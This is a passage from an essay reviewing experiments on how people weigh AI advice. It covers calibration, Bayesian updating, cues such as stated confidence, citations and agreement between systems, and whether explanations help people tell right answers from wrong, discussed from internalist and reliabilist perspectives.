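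Low-ability participants also tended to be poorly calibrated, so the people with the most to gain from AI often did not realise it. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, but they did not test this by training participants.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin, one of the researchers, later found a similar but weaker pattern among the 227 radiologists. Across 15 findings, their accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better improved by about half a percentage point more with AI. This association was not statistically significant when confidence was scored in two other ways, so it is less certain than the result for lay people.

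The right weight also depends on how accurate the AI is, which people often have to learn from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this with 240 people who used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. As participants saw its successes and failures, their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribed. Their estimates also carried over between tasks. A person who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with one 3 to 4 points higher.

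Neither result clearly shows a mistake. How quickly a person should revise her estimate depends on how much experience it rests on, so someone who has used chatbots for years has reason to revise slowly. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start over with each task, but a system's success at one task may be some evidence that it will do well at another.

### Does a departure from Bayes' rule make a belief unjustified?

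*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to identify the best response. The paper reviews 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants that much information in at least one condition.

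The radiologists saw measures of the AI's accuracy, a summary of how it compared with radiologists in earlier research, and 50 example X-rays with its predictions. But to find the right posterior, they also needed to know how informative each prediction was given what they had already seen. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this with a machine-learning model trained on thousands of assessments and the specialists' verdicts, a calculation no radiologist could have done. The researchers take no position on whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

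An internalist can't criticise a radiologist merely for missing a benchmark that she had no way to work out. But the radiologists knew that the AI had looked at the same X-ray and nothing else, so they had reason to suspect that its evidence overlapped with their own. They also had reason to take it seriously, because they knew it had matched or beaten radiologists in earlier research. An internalist could fairly criticise a radiologist who ignored both facts, although those facts don't determine whether she should end up at 40% or 46%. A better test would show radiologists many cases with their own estimate, the AI's prediction and the specialists' verdict side by side. If they still counted the same evidence twice, they would be harder to excuse.

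The age-guessing experiment has the same gap, because even the participants who knew how often the AI was right about each age group did not know how often it was right about faces that looked a certain way to them. Kovach and colleagues show that, without this information, almost any revision is consistent with Bayes' rule under some assumption about the AI, except that a person whose initial belief is exactly 0% or 100% should never revise it.

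Some of the assumptions needed are strange, however. A participant would have to think the recommendation had a likelihood ratio of about 18 to move from 2.5% to 32%, but only about 1.4 to move from 45% to 53%. She would therefore have to believe that the AI was very informative when she was nearly sure and almost useless when she was not. A more natural explanation is that she did not fully mean her first answer, or that the disagreement made her doubt it. Reconsidering a hasty estimate can be reasonable, but then the first number was not really the prior that Bayes' rule requires.

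Reaching the right posterior doesn't guarantee a justified belief either. The radiologist whose two errors cancelled arrived at the correct figure of 46%, but an internalist could object that she got there by bad reasoning. A reliabilist would ask whether her errors usually cancel or did so only this time.

For a reliabilist, accuracy matters more than how closely someone follows Bayes' rule. Radiologists' estimates were about as accurate with AI as without it, so if their unaided beliefs were reliable enough to be justified, their beliefs with AI generally were too. The generality problem applies here as well, because their estimates were less accurate when the AI was uncertain, and a reliabilist could count those cases as a separate process. Goldman's original account also required that the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her not to hold the belief. Most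 of these radiologists did have one, because they could have followed the AI, which was more accurate than they were. The 22% who were more accurate than the AI had less reason to follow it.

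## Do confidence, citations and agreement between systems guide people well?

People who can't check an AI's answer directly can judge it by cues, such as how confident it sounds, whether it cites sources or whether another system agrees. Reliabilists and internalists both have to ask whether answers with a cue are right more often than answers without it. If not, choosing answers by the cue doesn't yield a higher share of true beliefs, and the cue isn't a good reason to believe an answer.

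### What makes a cue useful

Suppose a chatbot gives Marta 100 answers, of which 80 are right. She accepts 90% of the answers that have a certain cue and 50% of those that don't.

| Cue | Right answers with the cue | Wrong answers with the cue | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Friendly tone | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
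| High stated confidence | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 80% | 60% |

The friendly tone raises her acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, so it doesn't help her tell them apart. Friendly answers are right 80% of the time, the same as the chatbot's answers overall. Confident answers are right in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%.

A friendly tone could still improve Marta's score, because this chatbot is usually right, but it would lower her score with a chatbot that was usually wrong.

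In most of the experiments below, researchers assigned cues without regard to whether the answer was right. These experiments can show whether a cue persuades people, but not whether it is related to accuracy in real products.

### Stated confidence

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of personal experiences, such as a car accident, were true. A fictitious AI lie detector rated each account from −50 (a lie) to +50 (the truth), with ratings nearer either end meaning greater confidence. Participants answered on the same scale. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

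People followed the more accurate AI only slightly more closely. When that AI called an account a lie, people rated the account 17 points more truthful than the AI did, on average. The gap was 22 points with the AI that was little better than chance.

People also moved further from the AI's rating when the AI was more confident. Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who always settles halfway between the AI's rating and zero will move 5 points from a rating of 10 and 20 points from a rating of 40. But when the researchers looked only at the size of the gap, it grew with confidence for accusations of lying but not for verdicts of truth. This suggests that people were particularly reluctant to accept confident accusations. Loconte and colleagues point out that people generally assume others are honest and that falsely accusing someone has harmful social consequences.

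The AI's confidence was random and so unrelated to whether its verdict was right, which means people could have ignored it without becoming less accurate. Their more serious mistake was departing so far from the accurate AI's ratings. Given a randomly chosen true account and a randomly chosen false one, that AI rated the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, while people who saw its ratings did so only 76% of the time. With the less accurate AI, the figures were 54% for the AI and 57% for people, a difference that could be due to chance. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its ratings.

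In a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants in total, showing the AI's confidence also reduced trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed US adults answers from Google's AI search summaries to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw coloured highlighting that marked how certain the AI was about different passages. They trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them. Li and Aral report that this happened whether the confidence was high or low. However, one version marked only uncertain passages and the other marked both certain and uncertain ones, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to an answer marked as certain throughout.

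According to *More Isn't Always Better*, earlier research found that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduce excessive agreement with AI. Hedging helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI hedges more when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, people may accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

Real confidence scores were a poor guide in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the study of question-answering teams. Nine teams of experienced trivia players each chose two AI teammates per round from a pool of 16. Teams answered each question before and after seeing both AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence score worked little better than chance. The scores were more useful for comparing answers from one system than answers from different systems, since a 90% score from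 one AI could mean something quite different from a 90% score from another. Teams seldom relied on the scores to choose between conflicting answers.

### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also show doubt by declining to answer. Suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right, but it declines to answer 20, including 12 it would have got wrong. It then gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%, so the answers it does give deserve more trust. If it declined 20 questions at random, it would still get only about 80% of the rest right.

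Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI that withheld advice at random, so that they could separate people's response to missing advice from any improvement in the advice itself. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, each with two good options and two or three poor ones. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions, and had been told that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help. All the advice recommended a good option, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

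Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

The fall among the other participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of participant probably is not. The result depended on how skilled people thought they were, but not measurably on how well they chose before seeing advice.

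Among self-rated experts, having the AI sometimes withhold advice seems to have kept their acceptance of its advice from falling. When their first answer was wrong, those whose AI always advised accepted its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes withheld advice accepted it 61% of the time before the AI first did so and 67% afterwards. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constant advice wears down people who feel able to judge it for themselves. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points in the table.

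Withholding advice in some cases therefore changed how readily people accepted the AI's advice, but did not improve the advice. This did no harm here because all the advice was sound. If a less reliable AI withheld advice at random, self-rated experts might accept more of its advice, including the bad advice.

### Citations

A citation can make an answer look well founded, and it also lets the reader check the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested both uses. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it.

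Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Random citations lost their trust advantage when participants checked them. Answers with a random citation that the participant had checked got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. In general, participants gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, but this does not show that checking reduced their trust, because they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

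Li and Aral found that broken or invented reference links increased trust about as much as valid ones. They also tested a line stating what percentage of users had found the answer helpful. They drew the percentage at random from either a high or a low range, and found that high percentages increased trust and low ones reduced it.

Neither experiment tested whether citations make people believe false answers, since an irrelevant citation doesn't make an answer false. A correct answer about the distance to the Moon is still correct if the link beside it leads to a page about cooking. The experiments do show that people trust an answer more when it has sources, even if they don't check them. An internalist could partly excuse this, because people who cite a source have usually read it, and readers may reasonably expect the same of a chatbot. The excuse is weaker when readers could see that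 a citation was irrelevant by moving the mouse over it.

### Agreement between systems

Agreement between AIs can be good evidence that an answer is right, but only if the AIs tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three AIs each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on 34% of questions and all three wrong on 3%, so a unanimous answer will be right about 93% of the time. If only two agree, their answer will be right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI's. If the three AIs always make the same mistakes, they will always agree but still be right only 70% of the time.

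Each AI in *More Isn't Always Better* was right on 70% of the cases. The table shows the switching and keeping rates for people with three AI advisers, where the advice is the majority's answer.

| Task | Switching rate, AIs divided | Switching rate, AIs unanimous | Keeping rate, AIs divided | Keeping rate, AIs unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Reoffending | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
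| Dating choices | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

When the AIs were unanimous, people corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. The share of mistakes they corrected and the share of correct answers they kept add up to about 1 whether the AIs were unanimous or divided, so people had little ability to tell a right majority from a wrong one. Following unanimous AIs more often was still sensible, because they were more accurate than the participants. A cue such as agreement can therefore show which answers deserve more trust without helping people find the errors among them.

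With five AIs, a single dissenter made people much less likely to switch to the majority's answer. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating choices. When the AIs split three to two, people became less confident on two of the three tasks, and the advice did not measurably improve their accuracy on any of them. They may have had little to gain from the advice, because a three-to-two majority would be right 70% of the time if the AIs' errors were independent, and participants were right about 64% of the time on their own.

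People may also take an AI's agreement with their own answer as confirmation. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that teams rarely made either kind of reliance error overall, but the error rates depended heavily on whether an AI agreed with the team's first answer.

| Type of error and situation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| **Underreliance:** the team was wrong and did not adopt a correct AI answer | 3.9% of 998 cases |
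| One AI had given the team's wrong answer | 64.5% of 31 cases |
| Neither AI had given it | 2.0% of 967 cases |
| **Overreliance:** the team was right but switched to a wrong AI answer | 1.7% of 666 cases |
| At least one AI had given the team's right answer | 0.5% of 604 cases |
| Neither AI had given it | 12.9% of 62 cases |

In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer. These cases accounted for about half of all missed corrections. Teams that had been confident in their first answer missed the correction in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams missed it in 3 of 10. These numbers are small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

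The overall rate of overreliance was low mainly because at least one AI usually supported the team's correct answer. When neither AI did, teams gave up a correct answer about one time in eight.

The teams that kept a wrong answer because one AI shared it may have been reasonable to do so. They and that AI outnumbered the one AI that disagreed, and when an AI shared a team's answer, the answer was right much more often than wrong. The teams might have done better to ask how the AI that disagreed had reached its answer.

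Teams were right every time they switched to an answer that both AIs gave. However, this count leaves out every case in which the team and both AIs were wrong, so it makes agreement look more reliable than it was.

### A warm tone

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half the time. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got answers with the same content that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional language. Participants could search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

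The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers). The results are therefore consistent with warmth persuading people equally whether the answer is right or wrong, like the friendly tone in Marta's table. The warm tone had no measurable effect on overall accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better*, giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational style had no average effect on accuracy or reliance.

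People did not check the chatbot's wrong answers more than its right ones. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to visit websites. People were more likely to visit them when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was an unreliable guide, because it made them more likely to reject the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

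Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who visited ordinary websites did not differ measurably in accuracy from those who didn't. The researchers did not assign people to use either source, so the second AI may not have caused the higher accuracy. The result fits the evidence that agreement between systems can be informative.

### Learning what a cue means

Agreement between AIs is the only one of these cues that clearly tracked accuracy in the experiments. The warm tone, irrelevant citations and invented approval ratings could persuade people but gave them no information about accuracy. Confidence scores and refusals to answer can be informative, but their meaning differs between systems, so people have to learn it for each one.

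People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants made repeated decisions with an AI whose confidence scores were too high for some people, too low for others, and reversed for another group, so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. People in every group learned to adjust. A computational model of their choices suggests that they revised both how much they trusted the AI in general and how strongly they responded to its confidence.

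The trivia teams also got better at choosing between their two AIs. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, the teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end. They had seen over several rounds which AIs tended to be right, but choosing different AI teammates may also have helped.

Feedback is less effective against an AI that argues for its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied conversations in which language models tried to persuade people of an answer. In the final trials without feedback, the models reversed people's beliefs 89% of the time when people had been unsure and 44% of the time when they had been confident. Feedback brought people's reliance closer to the model's actual reliability. But even after learning that a model had argued for a false answer four times in a row, people tended to rely on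 it more than chance would predict, except when they had been very confident in their own answer. In that group, reliance fell to 21%, which was not measurably above chance.

Ordinary users seldom get feedback this clear. Wolczynski and colleagues note that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait years to see how an investment turns out. Marta learned from her scan that one answer was correct. She would need to see several wrong answers to learn whether the chatbot sounds less sure when it is wrong, and the more accurate the chatbot is, the longer that will take.

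## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

In most experiments, explanations have made people follow AI advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. In a few tasks they have helped people catch errors, perhaps because they made the answers easier to check. An explanation still seems to offer more than a confidence score or a friendly tone, because it gives the user reasons to think about. If Marta's chatbot tells her that she probably has a clot because only one calf is swollen and she has just been on a long flight, she seems better placed to believe it than if it had only said "blood clot".

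### Explanations and rationales

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, surveyed the research and found mixed evidence that explanations increase people's trust in AI, as researchers have often assumed. Increasing trust does harm when the AI's answer is wrong. Visser, Peters and colleagues also point out that explanations can be used to expose wrong answers as well as to support right ones, and that researchers have tended to neglect the first use.

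A faithful explanation shows how the system computed its output. A rationale is a plausible argument for the output, which may have little to do with how the system arrived at it. Occlusion sensitivity, a method that aims to be faithful, covers one small patch of an image at a time and records how much the AI's score for its answer changes. It then produces a heat map highlighting the patches that changed the score most.

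Someone could test Marta's chatbot in a similar way by deleting the flight from her message and checking whether the answer changes. The chatbot's sentence about the flight is only a rationale, and the chatbot might have given the same answer if she had never mentioned flying. If it had wrongly diagnosed a pulled muscle, it could have written an equally plausible sentence about her heavy suitcase.

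Methods meant to explain a model's output faithfully can also fail. According to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, some heat maps change substantially when the image changes only slightly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) note in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that language models' explanations can also misrepresent how the models reached their decisions.

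A faithful explanation could expose an error by showing that the AI had relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark beside a mole in a photograph. A rationale can't do this, but readers can ask whether its facts are true and support the conclusion. The text explanations in the experiments below are best treated as rationales, because nobody showed that they described how the system actually produced its answers.

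### More weight on right and wrong answers

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. They earned more if their final estimates were accurate. The AI was right about 73% of the time, while the students averaged 62% on a preliminary test.

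The researchers randomly assigned students to receive advice with or without an explanation. They also varied whether the advice named one medicine or gave the AI's top two choices with probabilities. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct medicine after seeing the advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| With explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |

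Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would improve overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time.

The improvement seems to come from students relying on the AI more, not from better discrimination. When a student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised the probability that she gave the correct medicine from 74.6% to 88.4%. When her first choice was right and the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. These average probabilities work much like the switching and keeping rates, and their sum is about 1.10 with or without explanations, so the students were no better at telling when to rely on the AI.

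Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But students who received correct advice had often already chosen the same medicine, so they had less room to revise.

The researchers also calculated how accurate each student would have had to think the AI was for her revision to follow Bayes' rule. For example, a student who first gives every medicine 20%, and then gives the AI's choice 88%, is treating the AI as right 88% of the time. The averages were:

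| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy without explanation | 84% | 76% |
| Implied accuracy with explanation | 88% | 79% |
| Actual accuracy | 73% | 73% |

By this measure, students overestimated the AI when it explained its advice, even when the advice was wrong. But explanations added only three or four points, and most of the overestimate was there without them. The calculation also assumes that every recommendation deserves the same weight, so a student who recognized an especially sound recommendation and gave it extra weight would count as overestimating the AI.

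Explanations also reduced the benefit of showing the AI's uncertainty. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities assigned 18.2% to the correct medicine on average, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%. Students who saw probabilities still did better, perhaps partly because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct.

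Khanna and colleagues think the underlying problem is that language models write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. When people explain something they are unsure of, they often hesitate or hedge, which gives the listener a clue. In their mathematical model, the researchers assume that an AI's explanations are, on average, just as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. If that is true, people can't judge whether an answer is right by how convincing the explanation is.

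Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, directly tested the effect of persuasive explanations. They gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to judge either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

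Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no measurable effect on accuracy. Analyses the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate but also made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

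### Lay people and physicians

The effect of an explanation may depend on how much the reader already knows. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with skin diagnosis. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

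All participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read a text explanation. A separate language model wrote the text after the image classifier had answered, so the text was a rationale and may not reflect how the classifier reached its answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people had the AI's help.

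| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. In both cases, the effect was about one and a half times as large as with the answer alone. People who read text explanations also improved the most overall, but this only reflects how often the AI was right, and the overall differences between formats could be due to chance.

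Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described skin features that were not there, but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the text correctly described the mole as asymmetrical. A lay person could confirm this from the photograph but would not know that some benign moles are also asymmetrical.

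In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians listed possible diagnoses for photographs of many skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw.

Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on an easier task, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

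The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", defined as answering correctly only when the AI was right. This is some evidence that expertise helps, but someone who ignored the AI would also fit the definition if they knew too little to diagnose the cases it got wrong.

Text explanations helped physicians judge when they were right, raising the correlation between their confidence and accuracy from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. But text explanations improved accuracy the least, by about 18 points compared with 26 for the answer alone, and that difference could be due to chance.

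Whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgment may also matter. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's answer and text explanation before making their own diagnosis than among those who made their own diagnosis first. This comparison involves only about 19 physicians per group, and the order made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

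Explanations have helped dermatologists a little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The accuracy measure gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles, so the average gain does not show whether the dermatologists got better at catching the AI's errors.

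### When an explanation makes an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their model case is a maze, which can take a long time to solve. If the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. But people can't check a prediction about a student's grades from a list of the factors that influenced it, because knowing that study time counted for a lot doesn't show whether the student passed.

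Even in a maze, checking the explanation may let people confirm good advice but not identify bad advice. A route that crosses no walls proves that the exit can be reached, but one that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is faulty, since another route may lead to the same exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the benefit of being right, and tested this in five maze experiments with 731 people. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In some conditions, explanations made people accept fewer of them. So people who accept a wrong answer with an explanation may be able to find the mistake but think checking isn't worth the effort.

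*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of problem. In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a text explanation or a heat map. They could revise their answer and confidence each time.

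| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations also did not help people recover from errors. On puzzles where a student had first disagreed with a wrong AI answer, students were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. With only 27 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but a second study of 100 people on similar puzzles also found no measurable benefit.

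The third study used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Cohen and colleagues randomly assigned 80 students to four kinds of AI help and chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What students saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
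| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the AI's explanations helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, which is the pattern expected if explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Students who read the explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%, but they failed to correct more than half of its errors.

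The results may plausibly differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this extra work may have mattered, but the studies also used different models and explanations, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

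Another reason for caution is that the experts' explanations helped much less than the AI's, though both were about logic and in words. Cohen and colleagues took the experts' explanations from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations of law-school questions had not improved decisions. If ease of checking is what matters, the AI's explanations must have been easier to check, but nobody measured this. Each group also had only 20 students.

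A larger medical experiment provides weaker support than it first seems to. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors.

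But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The benefit of seeing the reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but there was no significant benefit among cases where the AI's answer was equally good in every format.

The reasoning also didn't make radiologists less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. They followed about 30% of them with the reasoning and 25–31% without it. With a third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the AI's wrong first choice much more often, in 63–80% of cases.

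The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94%) as when it was sound (91%). They had the knowledge to assess the reasoning, but they may have recognised the right diagnosis for themselves and paid little attention to the argument.

People do seem to respond to some visible flaws. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers specifically. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also reports that explanations that draw attention to inconsistencies can reduce overreliance. Readers can spot a contradiction without expertise, but checking for contradictions won't catch a wrong explanation that is consistent.

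### Being given a reason and having one

When advice can't be checked against a right answer, people may want reasons for other purposes. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. The researchers used a questionnaire to work out which values mattered most to each person and which decision those values favoured.

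People chose an adviser that appealed to their values but recommended against the decision they favoured in 40% of cases. They chose one that matched both their values and their decision in 31%, and one that matched only their decision in 29%. So they did not simply pick whoever agreed with them, and some may have wanted to hear the best case for the other side.

The preference weakened when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what each would say. It is also unclear how often the advisers disagreed with participants, because the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire. The study measured which advisers people prefer, not whether reasons help them recognise good advice.

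The experiments on accuracy count against the general claim that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. They do not refute the internalist view that good reasons justify a belief, because being given a reason is different from having one. For the chatbot's explanation to give Marta a good reason to believe she has a clot, she must have grounds for thinking that only one calf is swollen and that this, together with the flight, makes a clot likely. She can see the swelling herself, but unless she already knows something about clots, she has to trust the chatbot for the rest, and its reliability is in question.

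A doctor who reads the same explanation can judge both parts of it, so an internalist can say that it gives her a better reason than it gives Marta. Xu draws a similar distinction in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. Experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but for people with less experience it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

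The lay people who misjudged the asymmetrical mole are a harder case for an internalist. They could see the asymmetry, which is a warning sign for melanoma, so an internalist might call their belief justified even though it was false. To test whether having reasons helps, researchers would need to record which participants understood and checked the explanation, and whether those participants were better at telling right answers from wrong.

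A reliabilist would look instead at how often people end up with true beliefs. By that standard, the explanations helped the medical students slightly, raising their accuracy by 3.3 points. But this depended on the AI usually being right, and the same explanations from a much worse AI would have made the students' beliefs less reliable.

Marta could check the explanation by looking up in a medical reference whether long flights raise the risk of clots and whether swelling in one calf is a typical sign. She would then have reasons that did not depend on trusting the chatbot, and it would matter little whether the flight had really influenced its answer.

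## Is accuracy enough, or must an AI system be understood?

Hardly anyone who uses a modern AI system can follow how it reaches its answers, and even the engineers who build such systems only partly can. Some philosophers think a person needs an account of how the system produced an answer to be justified in believing it. Others think good evidence of the system's accuracy is enough. The second view fits better with how people treat other technology, but its defenders have to specify whether the system's accuracy or the user's counts, and on which questions.

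### The transparency view

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know everything about it that matters to its result. Durán and Formanek (2018) write in *Grounds for trust* that she would need access to every step, and enough time to check them all, to overcome this. Someone who understands the hardware could do that for a tiny program that displays "hello world", but no human could do it for a large simulation or a neural network.

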